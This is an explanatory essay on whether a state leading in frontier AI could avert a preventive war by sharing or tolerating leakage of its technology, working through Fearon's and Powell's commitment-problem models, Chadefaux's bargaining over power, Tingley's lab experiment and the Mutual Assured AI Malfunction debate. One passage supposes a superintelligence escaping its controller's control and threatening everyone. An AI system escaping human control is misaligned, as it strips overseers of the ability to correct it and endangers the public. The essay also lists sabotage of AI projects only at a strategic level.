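# Sharing frontier AI with a rival state, or letting it leak, as a way to avert war

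## Why a lead in AI might provoke an attack, and what sharing is meant to change

One proposal for preventing war between states competing in artificial intelligence (AI) is for the leading state to let its rival have some of its technology. The leader might share it under an agreement or tolerate the rival stealing or copying it. The hope is that a rival that expects to stay roughly level will have no reason to start a war while it still can.

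In this debate, the leader is the state ahead in frontier AI (the most capable AI systems at a given time), and the rival is the competing state behind it. Diffusion is the spread of an AI capability from the leader to other states, by any route. Most writers have the United States and China in mind. In November 2026 the two governments were setting up a dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's word for very advanced AI. It is to cover testing methods and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Donald Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month, according to the blogger jacquesthibs in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Neither the dialogue nor the guardrails would transfer AI capability between the two countries.

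Suppose the leader's best developer is six months from finishing a system that does scientific and engineering work better than people do, and the rival's developers are a year behind. The rival's intelligence service warns that the new system might soon find the rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or design a missile defence that stops whatever survives a first strike. In two years, the rival's nuclear weapons may no longer deter the leader. The rival's ministers can wait and hope, or they can sabotage the project, bomb the data centres that house its chips, or go to war while their deterrent still works.

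Strategists do voice these fears. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects them, along with the worry behind the six-month deadline. That worry is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which build better ones again, so that a small lead quickly grows large. An OpenAI paper on international security illustrates the possible speed. If AI packed a century of military science into each decade, then before the last planned Columbia-class missile submarine was first deployed, military science would already be fifty years past the level now expected at the end of that submarine's service.

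In the hypothetical case, the rival fears a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every other state, including nuclear powers, and keep that position. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it is far from clear that AI could give anyone such a lead. They add that whether it could may not affect the risk of war, because a government acts on what it believes about its enemy's technology, and it may believe the enemy will gain that lead.

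### Why states fight wars that cost both of them

A preventive attack is one that a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later. It may be cyber sabotage, a strike on data centres or full war. In a pre-emptive attack, by contrast, the attacker moves because striking first carries a military advantage. Preventive attack is puzzling even though it seems prudent, and the argument for sharing AI follows from the solution to that puzzle.

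War is destructive, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it ends in. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two players who must divide $100. Either can refuse to bargain and fight instead, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average ($50 less $20). Both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30, so there is a wide range of peaceful bargains. Fearon shows that such a range always exists under fairly weak assumptions: the states accept that there is some true chance of either side winning, they do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and they can divide whatever they are quarrelling over. The puzzle is why reasonable governments sometimes fail to reach such a bargain.

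Fearon finds two explanations for war convincing. The first is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reason to bluff. The second is the commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but fails because one of them cannot bind itself to keep it once it is stronger. No court or police force can make states keep their agreements.

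Fearon treats preventive war as a commitment problem, which a version of the $100 game with made-up numbers illustrates. The two states divide $100 every year for five years. A war costs each side $20 once, and the winner takes the full $100 each year from then on. The odds of winning are even this year, but from next year the leader would win nine times in ten.

If the rival attacks now, each side can expect $230 (half of $500, less $20). An equal split for five years would give each of them $250, so both would prefer that to war. But next year the rival could expect only $20 from a war (a tenth of $400, less $20), and the leader would have no reason to leave it more than that for the remaining four years. Even if the leader gave up this year's entire $100 to buy goodwill, the rival would end with $120, so it attacks now. Neither side has miscalculated, and the leader would gladly have signed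 the equal split, but it could not convince the rival that it would keep to the split after the odds had changed.

The power shift is the expected change in each side's chance of winning a war. Fearon gives an exact threshold for when the shift makes attack worthwhile, based on how its size compares with the damage a war would do to the declining state. In the AI case, the declining state is the rival. Even if its own systems improve every month, it is in decline if the leader's improve faster.

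This mechanism can operate even if the leading state is not malicious. In Fearon's account, the weakening state need not expect an invasion; it attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept". He gives the example of 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia could in principle have promised never to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had every reason to break that promise, so it was not worth offering. Fearon does not claim that this logic caused the First World War on its own, only that it made Berlin more willing to risk war.

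With AI, a rival may fear something worse than a bad bargain. In the extreme case, which Patell and Guest call "trampling", the leader uses its advantage to end the rival's existence as a state. A government that thinks trampling is likely would accept very large risks to prevent it, possibly including nuclear war.

### What a leader can give away or lose

Frontier AI is not a single object like a warhead, and the parts of it travel in different ways.

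The most portable part is the model weights, the file of learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) explains that the weights deserve special protection because they combine the results of the computing power, prepared data and improved algorithms used in training. In some cases, a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

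A state that has a model's weights but few advanced chips can run fewer copies of it and will struggle to train a successor, which takes many more chips than running the model. Because chips are physical goods, a government can count them, tax them and stop them at a border, though smugglers get some through.

Know-how, meaning the methods that make training cheaper and more reliable, is harder to see, and much of it is in employees' heads. By 2023 the leading developers had become reluctant to publish even basic details of their models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) concludes that efficiency improvements then spread mainly through employees who changed companies.

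A rival can also learn from a model without having a copy of it, by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. Researchers at Stanford built a small model called Alpaca this way, starting from the open weights of Meta's Llama and using answers from an OpenAI system. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) describes Alpaca as a compact model with output similar to the original's. Anyone who sells access to a model over the internet faces this risk.

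A leader that wants to share can offer its rival model weights, hosted access (the rival's users send requests to a model that stays on the leader's machines), chips, know-how, or a place in a joint project. Leakage is diffusion that the leader does not arrange, including theft, copying a model from its outputs, chip smuggling, staff who change employers, and published research. A company posting its weights for anyone to download also counts as leakage, unless its government arranged the release.

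An offer to share can come with conditions. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a pact in which the leading state shares technical discoveries and the lagging state agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on international benefit-sharing, reserves the term "power-sharing" for sharing that changes the relative power of giver and receiver, which is the kind at issue here. Giving a rival a system that could design weapons might affect the fear of war, but selling it medical software would not.

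The leader gets nothing in return for leakage. Leakage is still partly a policy choice, because a government can leave gaps it could close in laboratory security, chip export enforcement and limits on publication. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that a leader could lose a substantial part of its lead to operations less ambitious than stealing model weights.

Offers and leaks also differ in what each side knows afterwards. Both governments know the terms of an offer. After a theft, the leader may not know what was taken and may still believe in a lead it no longer has. The rival could correct that belief only by exposing its spies. If the two governments disagree about the balance of power, they face the other problem Fearon describes, in which private information keeps them from finding a peaceful bargain.

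### The war to stop the leader and the war to keep the monopoly

The state leading in AI might also be the one to attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examines whether states might go to war to deny others artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a wide range of tasks. A rival might attack to prevent a monopoly on AGI, while a leader that already had the monopoly might attack to preserve it, for instance by striking the data centres of a rival that was about to catch up.

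Fearon's reasoning applies to both wars. The rival might fight to stop the leader because it expects to be weaker later. The leader might fight to keep its monopoly for the same reason, since each month of the rival's progress reduces an advantage the leader may never have again.

Sharing or leaking frontier AI reduces the rival's reason to attack by shrinking the leading state's advantage, but that shrinking advantage might prompt the leading state to attack. A government that offers to share has presumably accepted a smaller lead, though its successor may not. Leakage is more dangerous because nobody in the leading government agreed to it, and officials who discover a large theft may conclude that they have weeks to act. Any estimate of what sharing does for peace therefore has to count both the risk of attack by the rival, which it may reduce, and the risk of attack by the leading state,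 which it may increase.

### The argument for sharing

The basic idea already appears in Fearon, who observes that a rising state can have an incentive to transfer away or limit some of its new strength, because doing so may spare it an attack. He sees the old European practice of "compensation" as an example. A state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains, so that they would not fight to undo its success.

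Applied to AI, the argument needs four premises:

1. The rival fears the coming power shift enough to attack.
2. Diffusion makes the shift smaller.
3. The rival believes that the diffusion is real.
4. The leader loses less by the diffusion than by war.

Patell and Guest list three things a rival may be unsure of: whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the leader is on course to get one, and whether the leader would use it to trample others. If the rival gave each an even chance, assuming the ones before it were true, it would put the danger at one in eight. It is open to argument whether that is enough reason to start a war with a nuclear power. Some strategists expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

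Whether sharing AI shrinks the shift in power depends on how far apart it leaves the two sides' systems. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers this for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. It argues that no threshold gives supremacy to whichever state reaches it a week early, and that China is unlikely to be disempowered if its systems always stay nearly as good as American ones. If AI is speeding up its own development, though, a model handed over in March may be nearly useless by September, because the leader has spent those months building a much better one. A single transfer would then do little. The leader would have to keep the gap small month after month, and share enough chips and know-how for the rival to use what it received.

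The argument includes a premise about belief because whether a rival holds back from attacking depends on what AI it thinks it has. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to measure than planes and missiles, which can be counted. A rival that receives a model may suspect that the leader has kept a better one or planted a flaw in the copy.

Patell and Guest, defending a different policy, argue that reassuring an adversary serves American interests and is not an undue concession, because a war with a near-equal would badly harm the United States even if it had a good chance of winning. An advocate of sharing could make the same argument, but would have to weigh a certain loss from sharing against a war that is only possible. A leader that puts the chance of war at one in twenty, and expects sharing to remove that chance entirely, should give up no more than a twentieth of what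 it would lose in the war. If sharing also raises the chance of a war to keep the monopoly, the leader should give up less.

Patell and Guest defend a policy of restraint, in which the leader keeps its advantage and tries to convince others that it will not use that advantage to destroy them. Restraint faces the commitment problem, because the leader asks for trust when it has most to gain from breaking its word. Sharing is meant to avoid this problem by changing what the leader could do.

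Opponents object that sharing AI capability gives the rival more bargaining leverage, since the rival could do more if talks failed, and that the leader cannot take the capability back. Fearon identified the same problem with ceding strategic territory, where a state may prefer war to a small concession because the receiver cannot commit to not using its new strength to demand more.

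## How much sharing would remove the motive for war

How much the leader loses by sharing depends on how much of its advantage it would have to give away. Fearon's general version of the $100 game, in which the figures can vary and the quarrel has no end date, can give a rough estimate. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) makes a different assumption about who sets the terms of peace, which changes the estimate a great deal.

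### The rival's choice

Two states divide a pie of size 1 every year, forever. The pie stands for whatever they quarrel over, such as territory or influence. Each state cares a little less about next year than about this one, so it multiplies the pie's value by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, for each year it has to wait. If δ is 0.9, all the pies together are worth 1/(1−δ), or 10, today.

The rival would win a war this year with probability p. The winner takes every pie from then on, and fighting causes the rival a one-time loss worth c pies. Fighting now is therefore worth p/(1−δ) − c to the rival. Next year, after the leader's advance in AI, the rival's chance of winning falls by d, the power shift, to p−d and stays there. A war would then be worth only (p−d)/(1−δ) − c.

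In Fearon's version the leader proposes a division each year, and the rival accepts it or fights. After the shift, the leader proposes the smallest share that keeps the rival from fighting, so peace from next year on is worth to the rival exactly what war would be worth. Because of the commitment problem, the leader can be generous only this year, and the most it can concede is the whole pie. So the rival attacks if

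p/(1−δ) − c > 1 + δ[(p−d)/(1−δ) − c]

The left side is war now. The right side is the whole pie this year plus the discounted value of a weak position afterwards. Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) gives

p − (1−δ)c > (1−δ) + δp − δd − δ(1−δ)c

and collecting the terms leaves

δd > (1−δ)(1−p) + (1−δ)²c

Fearon writes the same condition using the leader's chance of winning, which rises from p₁ = 1−p to p₂ = 1−p+d. In his form, the rival attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > (1−δ)²c.

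The left side of the final inequality is the power shift, discounted because it is a year away. The two terms on the right are the rival's reasons not to attack. The first comes from this year's concession, since peace gives the rival the whole pie for certain, while war gives it the pie only with probability p. The second comes from the cost of war and is surprisingly small. The rival loses c if it fights now, but it loses nearly as much if it waits, because the leader will use the rival's reluctance to bear that cost next year to drive a harder bargain.

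Better intelligence or a hotline would not help, because here, as in the $100 game, neither side has miscalculated. Fearon adds that the rival also has a commitment problem. If it could commit now to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, the leader would gain no leverage from the shift, and the rival would have no need to attack this year. But the leader knows that next year a weakened rival would rather accept the bad terms than fight.

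### An illustration

Suppose δ is 0.9, the rival would win a war today with probability 0.4, and it would lose one year's pie by fighting. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them for the United States and China.

Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to the rival. The condition above gives a threshold of (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 1)/0.9, or about 0.078. If the leader's advance would cut the rival's chance of winning by less than that, concessions alone can keep the peace. If the advance would instead cut it by 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.1, war next year would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to the rival. The best peace would then be worth only 1 to the rival, against 3 for fighting now, so it would attack. To prevent this by sharing AI, the leader would have to cancel about 0.22 of the 0.3 shift, or 74%.

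The result is sensitive to the assumptions. The table changes one at a time and keeps the rest as they were.

| Assumption changed | Smallest shift that makes attack pay | Part of a 0.3 shift that sharing must cancel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.078 | 74% |
| Rival more patient (δ = 0.95) | 0.034 | 89% |
| Rival less patient (δ = 0.85) | 0.132 | 56% |
| War costs the rival 2 | 0.089 | 70% |
| Leader can concede only half of this year's pie | 0.022 | 93% |
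| War costs the rival 5 | none | 0% |

The row on half the pie is probably more realistic than the first row, since no government is likely to concede everything in dispute for a year. The less the leading state can concede in other ways, the more AI it has to share.

A more patient rival has a stronger motive for war, because it gives more weight to the long period of weakness after the shift. In many other repeated games, by contrast, cooperation gets easier when the players care more about the future.

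The last row is nuclear deterrence. If war costs the rival five years of the whole pie, attacking is worth 4 − 5 = −1. The rival would do better to stay at peace and receive nothing, so the leader has no need to share. (Putting c = 5 into the formula gives a threshold of about 0.12, which is wrong because the formula assumes that the leader can push the rival's payoff down to the value of a war. Here that value is below zero, and the smallest share of a pie is zero.) With these numbers, raising the cost of war from 0 to 3 moves the threshold only from 0.067 to 0.1. Once the cost passes 3, no shift of any size makes attacking worthwhile, because war is then worth less than the single pie the leader can hand over this year.

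Nuclear deterrence doesn't settle the matter if the rival fears being trampled, because peace could then be worse for it than getting nothing. Suppose the rival thinks trampling would be as bad as the full damage of a nuclear war, a loss of 5, and that it would otherwise get nothing after this year. Attacking is then better for it if it puts the chance of trampling above about 44%, well above the earlier estimate of one in eight. If it counts trampling as a loss of 20, the threshold drops to about 11%, and one in eight is enough. So the case for sharing between nuclear powers depends mostly on how likely and how terrible the rival thinks trampling would be, and very little on ordinary bargaining over territory or trade.

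The cost also depends on the kind of attack. Covert sabotage of a data centre might cost the rival far less than 5, even with some risk of escalation, so a rival deterred from war may still be tempted by sabotage.

### Who keeps the savings from peace

Powell's condition for war is more general. The bargaining surplus, the amount that peace saves, is what there is to divide minus the sum of what each side could secure by fighting. If the leader's prospects in a war improve from one year to the next by more than this surplus, after discounting next year's prospects, bargaining breaks down and at least one side fights.

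In the illustration, suppose that war would cost the leader 1 as well. The pies are worth 10 in total, and war is worth 5 to the leader and 3 to the rival. That leaves a surplus of 2, the sum of the two sides' costs of war. War next year would be worth 5 + 10d to the leader. Multiplying that by the discount factor of 0.9 and subtracting the 5 that war is worth now gives 9d − 0.5, which exceeds the surplus when d is more than about 0.28.

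With the same odds and costs, Powell's threshold is about 0.28 and Fearon's is about 0.078. If the shift is 0.3, sharing has to cancel about 7% of it on Powell's condition and 74% on Fearon's. The thresholds differ because the two models give the savings from peace to different sides. In Fearon's model, the leader sets the terms after the shift and keeps all the savings. In Powell's, the declining rival sets the terms, so the leader gets only what it could win by fighting and the rival expects a better future.

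Neither extreme seems likely, and a leader could not know where between them it would end up when deciding how much to share. A shift above 0.28 leads to war however the two sides bargain. Between 0.078 and 0.28, the outcome depends on whether the rival can expect to keep some of the savings once it is weaker. An institution that reliably gave the rival part of the savings could replace a good deal of sharing, but it would have to keep working as the leader became more able to ignore it.

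Powell also models the damage from war differently. In Fearon's model it is a one-off loss, which hardly matters to a government that cares about the distant future. In Powell's, war permanently destroys a fixed share, w, of everything the states are dividing. When both sides are very patient, war follows if d(1−w) > w. If war destroyed a tenth of the value, the shift d would have to exceed 0.11 for war to follow, and if it destroyed a fifth, d would have to exceed 0.25. A rival with a 0.4 chance of winning cannot lose more than 0.4, so it would never attack if war destroyed more than about 29% of the value. The one-off loss seems to fit a raid on a data centre better, and the permanent share seems to fit a large war between nuclear powers.

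In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell warns that models of this kind are too general to calibrate seriously. He also finds it somewhat suspicious that war seems to need such a large shift in power. A state that sees its power slipping can usually move money from civilian spending to weapons and make up part of the loss. This objection has some force for AI, because a rival could respond to a lead by building more missiles or hiding its submarines better. It has less force if the lead arrives within months, before new weapons can enter service.

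### How fast the shift comes

The models assume that the whole shift happens between one year and the next. Suppose instead that the rival's chance of winning falls from 0.4 to 0.1 over four years, by 0.075 a year. Each step is below that year's threshold, which starts at 0.078 and rises as the rival weakens. The leader can then avoid war without cancelling any of the shift. It would make large concessions, between 75% and 98% of the pie in each of the four years, and the rival would never do better by attacking.

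With partial sharing, the rival would still end up much weaker, but it could lose little enough each year for the leader to compensate it. The leader could get the same effect without sharing anything, by bringing AI into its armed forces more slowly. An intelligence explosion would be hard to handle by either means, since the rival's full loss of 0.3 might come in one step.

Sharing can also backfire if it is badly timed. Suppose the leader hands over a system that raises the rival's chance of winning by 0.1 both this year and afterwards. The rival's chance now falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so the shift is still 0.3, but war this year is worth 4 to the rival instead of 3. The transfer has therefore made the problem worse. To reduce the drop, the leader needs to give help that matters more after the advance than before it. A promise of future chips might do that if the rival believed it, but a gift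 of finished weapons technology might not.

### Bargaining over power itself

Fearon only mentions the idea that a rising state might give up some of its new strength to avoid an attack. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, argues formally that a rational rising state would make this offer itself.

His model has two periods. It begins with the standard result that a large enough shift in power leads to war. He then lets the states bargain over military resources as well as territory, with each side's share of the resources determining its chance of winning in the next period. In this version war never happens, however large or fast the original shift. The rising state gives up resources it could later have used against its rival, so peace does not depend on its promise to behave well.

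The illustration shows why the leader would agree to share. If the rival attacks, war is worth 5 to the leader. If the leader instead shares enough AI to bring the shift down to 0.078 and concedes this year's pie, the rival gets the 3 that war would have given it and the leader gets the remaining 7. The leader could also cancel the whole shift, concede only 0.3 of the pie each year, and still get 7. In the model, sharing power and making concessions this year are two ways to give the rival the same 3. This comparison holds only if the rival really would attack, and it leaves out further demands the rival might make with its new strength.

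Chadefaux lists cases of states bargaining over power. The signatories of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited their fleets and scrapped 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul held his navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid alarming the British into an attack. When Russian victories over Turkey in 1769 threatened to upset the balance of power, the partition of Poland gave Austria territory to make up for Russia's gains. France and Germany placed their coal and steel under a common authority in 1951, partly so that neither could rearm unnoticed.

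In the cases of Choiseul and the naval treaty, states limited themselves, which resembles slowing AI development more than transferring AI. Poland and the coal and steel community come closer to sharing. Restraint failed in 1914. On 30 July the French prime minister ordered his troops to withdraw ten kilometres from the German border, an order that General Joffre later reversed, and war followed within days. Chadefaux suspects that successes are more common than they look, because states often hold back quietly before a crisis starts. That is plausible, but it makes his argument hard to test, since a war that nobody came near to fighting leaves little evidence of what prevented it.

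He is explicit about when bargaining over power can fail, and several of his conditions seem to apply to AI.

Chadefaux notes that a state cannot transfer some kinds of strength, such as morale, training, knowledge and experience. He thinks this matters less than it might, because they mostly multiply the value of material forces, which a state can give up. This is a more serious problem for AI, because the leading state can hand over model weights far more easily than the know-how to build the next model.

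Some kinds of power can be transferred only in large pieces. Chadefaux's example is a state's first nuclear weapon. If a single transfer gives the rival that much power at once, the leader must choose between giving too little to prevent the rival's attack and giving so much that the leader fears the future instead. The leader can adjust how much it shares if AI adds military power gradually, but it may not be able to if one capability decides whether submarines can hide.

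Bargaining can also fail when every gain in wealth is also a gain in power. In Chadefaux's example, China might refuse to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. He shows that in such cases war can return if the two states value the future differently. The danger arises when the rising state cares little about the future, and so will not make sacrifices now, while the declining state cares about it a great deal. He guesses that democracies are less patient than autocracies, which would make a rising democracy and a declining autocracy the worst pair. The usual AI scenario has this pairing, with the United States ahead and China behind. But Chadefaux warns that nobody can observe how much a government discounts the future, and he offers no data to support his guess.

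A state that weakens itself to satisfy one neighbour also becomes weaker against the others. In a simple three-state model without alliances, Chadefaux finds that this added weakness can be enough to make war the better choice. Unlike a state that scraps ships, a leader that shares AI keeps its own copy and loses no strength against other countries unless the rival passes the system on. But the rival would still become stronger against its neighbours, some of which may be the leader's allies.

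Domestic politics is the last obstacle on his list. In 1930 an assassin attacked the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, after he signed a naval agreement that many right-wing politicians and the army considered treasonous. A later government may also abandon a schedule of concessions, so a deal that depends on repeated transfers brings back the commitment problem it was meant to solve.

### Motives that sharing would leave in place

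Even a deal that cancelled the power shift would not remove every reason to attack. Fearon compares two states facing a large first-strike advantage to gunslingers who both prefer peace to a fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. If striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, no peaceful division holds. An AI system that could find and destroy nuclear forces might create this kind of advantage. Sharing it would give both sides the same capability, but each would still have a reason to strike first.

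Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages cause many wars on their own. European leaders already believed strongly in these advantages before July 1914, yet they had kept the peace with the same weapons. He thinks first-strike advantages mainly narrow the range of acceptable bargains, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

Powell describes a separate motive, the cost of staying armed. Even if two evenly matched states can deter each other, one may decide that a war now would be cheaper than paying for deterrence indefinitely. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the United States had to pay to deter the Soviet Union without end, the cost might drive it to war or to some form of dictatorship. Sharing AI would not reduce this burden by itself, and two closely matched rivals might spend more than a leader and a distant follower.

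### Evidence for the mechanism

Direct evidence that shifting power leads people to reject good bargains is limited. The strongest statistical support Powell finds comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power are more likely to lock in their policies with rules that are hard to change. He thinks this evidence has limited relevance where institutions are weak, as they are between countries. He also cites a study of 30 civil wars, chosen at random from 139 that began after 1945, in which changes in foreign support for one side often coincided with the end of the fighting. That is consistent with an explanation based on power shifts, but the study concerns how wars end rather than how they start.

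In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested Fearon's model in a laboratory. He recruited 72 students, paired them anonymously, and had one member of each pair propose how to divide a pie worth $1. The other could accept or reject. Rejection cost each player 20 cents and set off a lottery for the whole pie in that round and all later ones. The proposer's probability of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 from the second round on. The proposer was thus in the leader's position, and the other player was in the rival's.

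Half the students played a version in which each round had a 70% chance of leading to another, and the other half played one with a 30% chance. This chance represents δ. In the 70% version, Fearon's condition holds and the rival should reject every first-round proposal. In the 30% version, it does not hold, and the leader should offer 73 cents, which the rival should accept. Each student played every other student in the session once, and then again in a second cycle.

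In the first cycle, players rejected 54% of first-round proposals in the 70% version and 55% in the 30% version. In the second cycle, when they had more experience, they rejected 63% in the 70% version and 51% in the 30% version. The second-cycle difference is in the predicted direction, but the evidence for it is fairly weak (one-sided p = 0.08).

Many of the rejections in the 30% version were sensible, because proposers offered an average of 56 cents in the first cycle and 63 in the second, less than the minimum the theory says the rival should accept. It is fairer to compare only proposals of 70 cents or more. In the second cycle, players rejected 61% of these in the 70% version and 35% in the 30% version, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

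People behaved more as the theory predicts when the future mattered more, and experience moved them closer to it, but they were still far from the predicted rates of 100% and 0%. Even in the second cycle, participants accepted nearly four in ten of the generous proposals that the theory says a rival should refuse. Tingley also ran the 70% version with students on a game theory course. Those who had already heard a lecture on repeated games were 9 percentage points more likely to reject, but the margin of error runs from −5 to 25, so this adds little.

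The experiment supports the claim that a longer future makes a coming power shift more dangerous. It doesn't show how large the shift has to be, because every pair faced the same one and no player could give up future strength. Tingley suggests varying the size of the shift in later work, and he says laboratory tests could examine Chadefaux's remedy, bargaining over power.

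## Whether a rival would attack out of fear of an AI advantage

In the models, the rival knows how far its chances will fall and how much a war would harm it. A real government has to guess at both, and the case for sharing assumes that its guesses would lead it to attack. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the RAND researcher Karl Mueller separates two conditions for such an attack. The rival's leaders would have to want to use force more than before, and they would have to decide that it was worth the risks. Sharing AI mainly weakens the desire to attack, so if an attack already looked hopeless or ruinous, the state ahead in AI would be giving up part of its lead for very little.

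### The argument that a rival would attack

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to sabotage the project of any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. In their view, the project threatens a rival's survival however it turns out. The leader could use a superintelligence it controls to dominate everyone else, and a superintelligence that escaped its control could threaten everyone. They conclude that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities."

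They describe a ladder of possible attacks that starts with spying on developers' messages and devices. The next rung is covert sabotage, such as bribing or extorting an insider to tamper with training data, or quietly making chips fail more often so that the finished model performs poorly. The attacks then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, physical strikes on the same targets, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. They put the theft of model weights on the same rung as covert sabotage, although theft gives the attacker a capability and sabotage only deprives the rival of one.

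Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the target could not protect itself. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles. Burying them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and they would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. A state planning a bid for dominance should therefore expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and so should not begin. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear what they would attack and when, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals don't attack facilities that only run consumer chatbots.

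If a rival might attack because it fears either domination by the leader or the leader losing control of its AI, sharing could address only part of the danger. A rival that received a copy of the leader's best system would have less reason to fear domination, but as much reason as before to fear that the leader might lose control of the next system. The rival might also now be running a dangerous system of its own.

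People who want the United States to race to build artificial superintelligence assume that it would give the first state to have it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their survival first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from these assumptions without defending them. It argues that a Chinese government with the same beliefs would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might go to war to stop it.

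Some analysts expect a rival to consider cyberattacks, conventional strikes or even tactical nuclear weapons, since a full nuclear war would be as bad for it as losing the AI race. They think the non-nuclear options may make an attack more likely, because the rival could hope that the United States would not respond with full force. The rival would have to attack before a superintelligence gave its owner a decisive advantage, because after that it could no longer deter the owner.

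They allow three ways in which the leader could race without a serious risk of war:

- The rival has not grasped what superintelligence would mean. But then the rival is not racing either, and the leader has lost its reason to hurry.
- The leader hides its progress. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide a project of this size, given the energy, buildings, supply chains and researchers it needs.
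- The rival thinks it has a good enough chance of winning to prefer racing to fighting. This requires a very close race, with no margin left for safety.

The last of these is close to the situation sharing is meant to produce. Katzke and Futerman's worry about safety applies here too, since two states with nearly equal AI have little time to check whether their systems are safe, unless the sharing agreement also slows them both down.

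They also see a dilemma in espionage. If the rival can steal from an American project, it can keep pace, and the project gains the United States little. If security is good enough to prevent theft, the rival may turn to force. Very tight security would probably also mean concentrating the work in a few places, making it easier to destroy in one attack.

The argument works well against advocates of racing, who can hardly claim both that superintelligence would give total dominance and that China would not mind. It is weaker as a forecast because it describes what a government would fear if it held certain beliefs, and Katzke and Futerman offer little evidence that China's leaders hold them. The rival would also have to think that a limited attack could destroy enough of the project to erase the American lead.

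### Whether an attack could stop an AI programme

Some RAND analysts disagree sharply with Hendrycks and colleagues on this point. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is not credible. Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Intelligence about the other side's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

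The two sides seem to have different targets in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues are thinking of a single training run on one enormous cluster of chips, which a saboteur could spoil by corrupting data or cutting off the cooling. The RAND essay is about a national industry with many companies, sites and models. Both may be right about their own case. Spoiling a training run would delay a company, perhaps by months, but the company would still have its chips, staff and methods and could start again. To prolong the delay, a rival would have to repeat the sabotage against a target that was looking for it. If a lead of a few months were decisive, though, a single delay of that length might be enough for the rival.

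Mueller points out that what an attacker stands to lose matters as much as its chance of success. Strong defences discourage an invasion because an invader has a lot to lose. Some attacks on AI projects would risk very little, so they may be worth trying even if they will almost certainly fail. A state that expects to stay hidden is also hard to deter with threats of retaliation. But he notes that attacks small enough to hide may do limited damage. The most likely attack is therefore probably covert sabotage, and a large strike on American territory seems much less likely.

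The kind of attack a rival would make affects how much the leader gains by sharing. Preventing a war between nuclear powers would be worth a great deal, but preventing some hacking might not be, especially as the leader could reduce the damage in other ways. Retaliation in kind may not help much, since Mueller and two colleagues compare a losing state to a chess player who would gladly give up a rook to take the opponent's queen.

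As an alternative, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes. The strategy does not aim to win the AI race or slow it down. It conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which depends on leaving data centres exposed. Mueller describes the general problem as a trade-off, in which a government cannot maximise both its own protection and the reassurance that its vulnerability gives rivals.

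### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have faced a similar choice when an enemy was trying to build nuclear weapons, and some have sometimes used force to prevent the power shift. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's enrichment equipment without an open attack.

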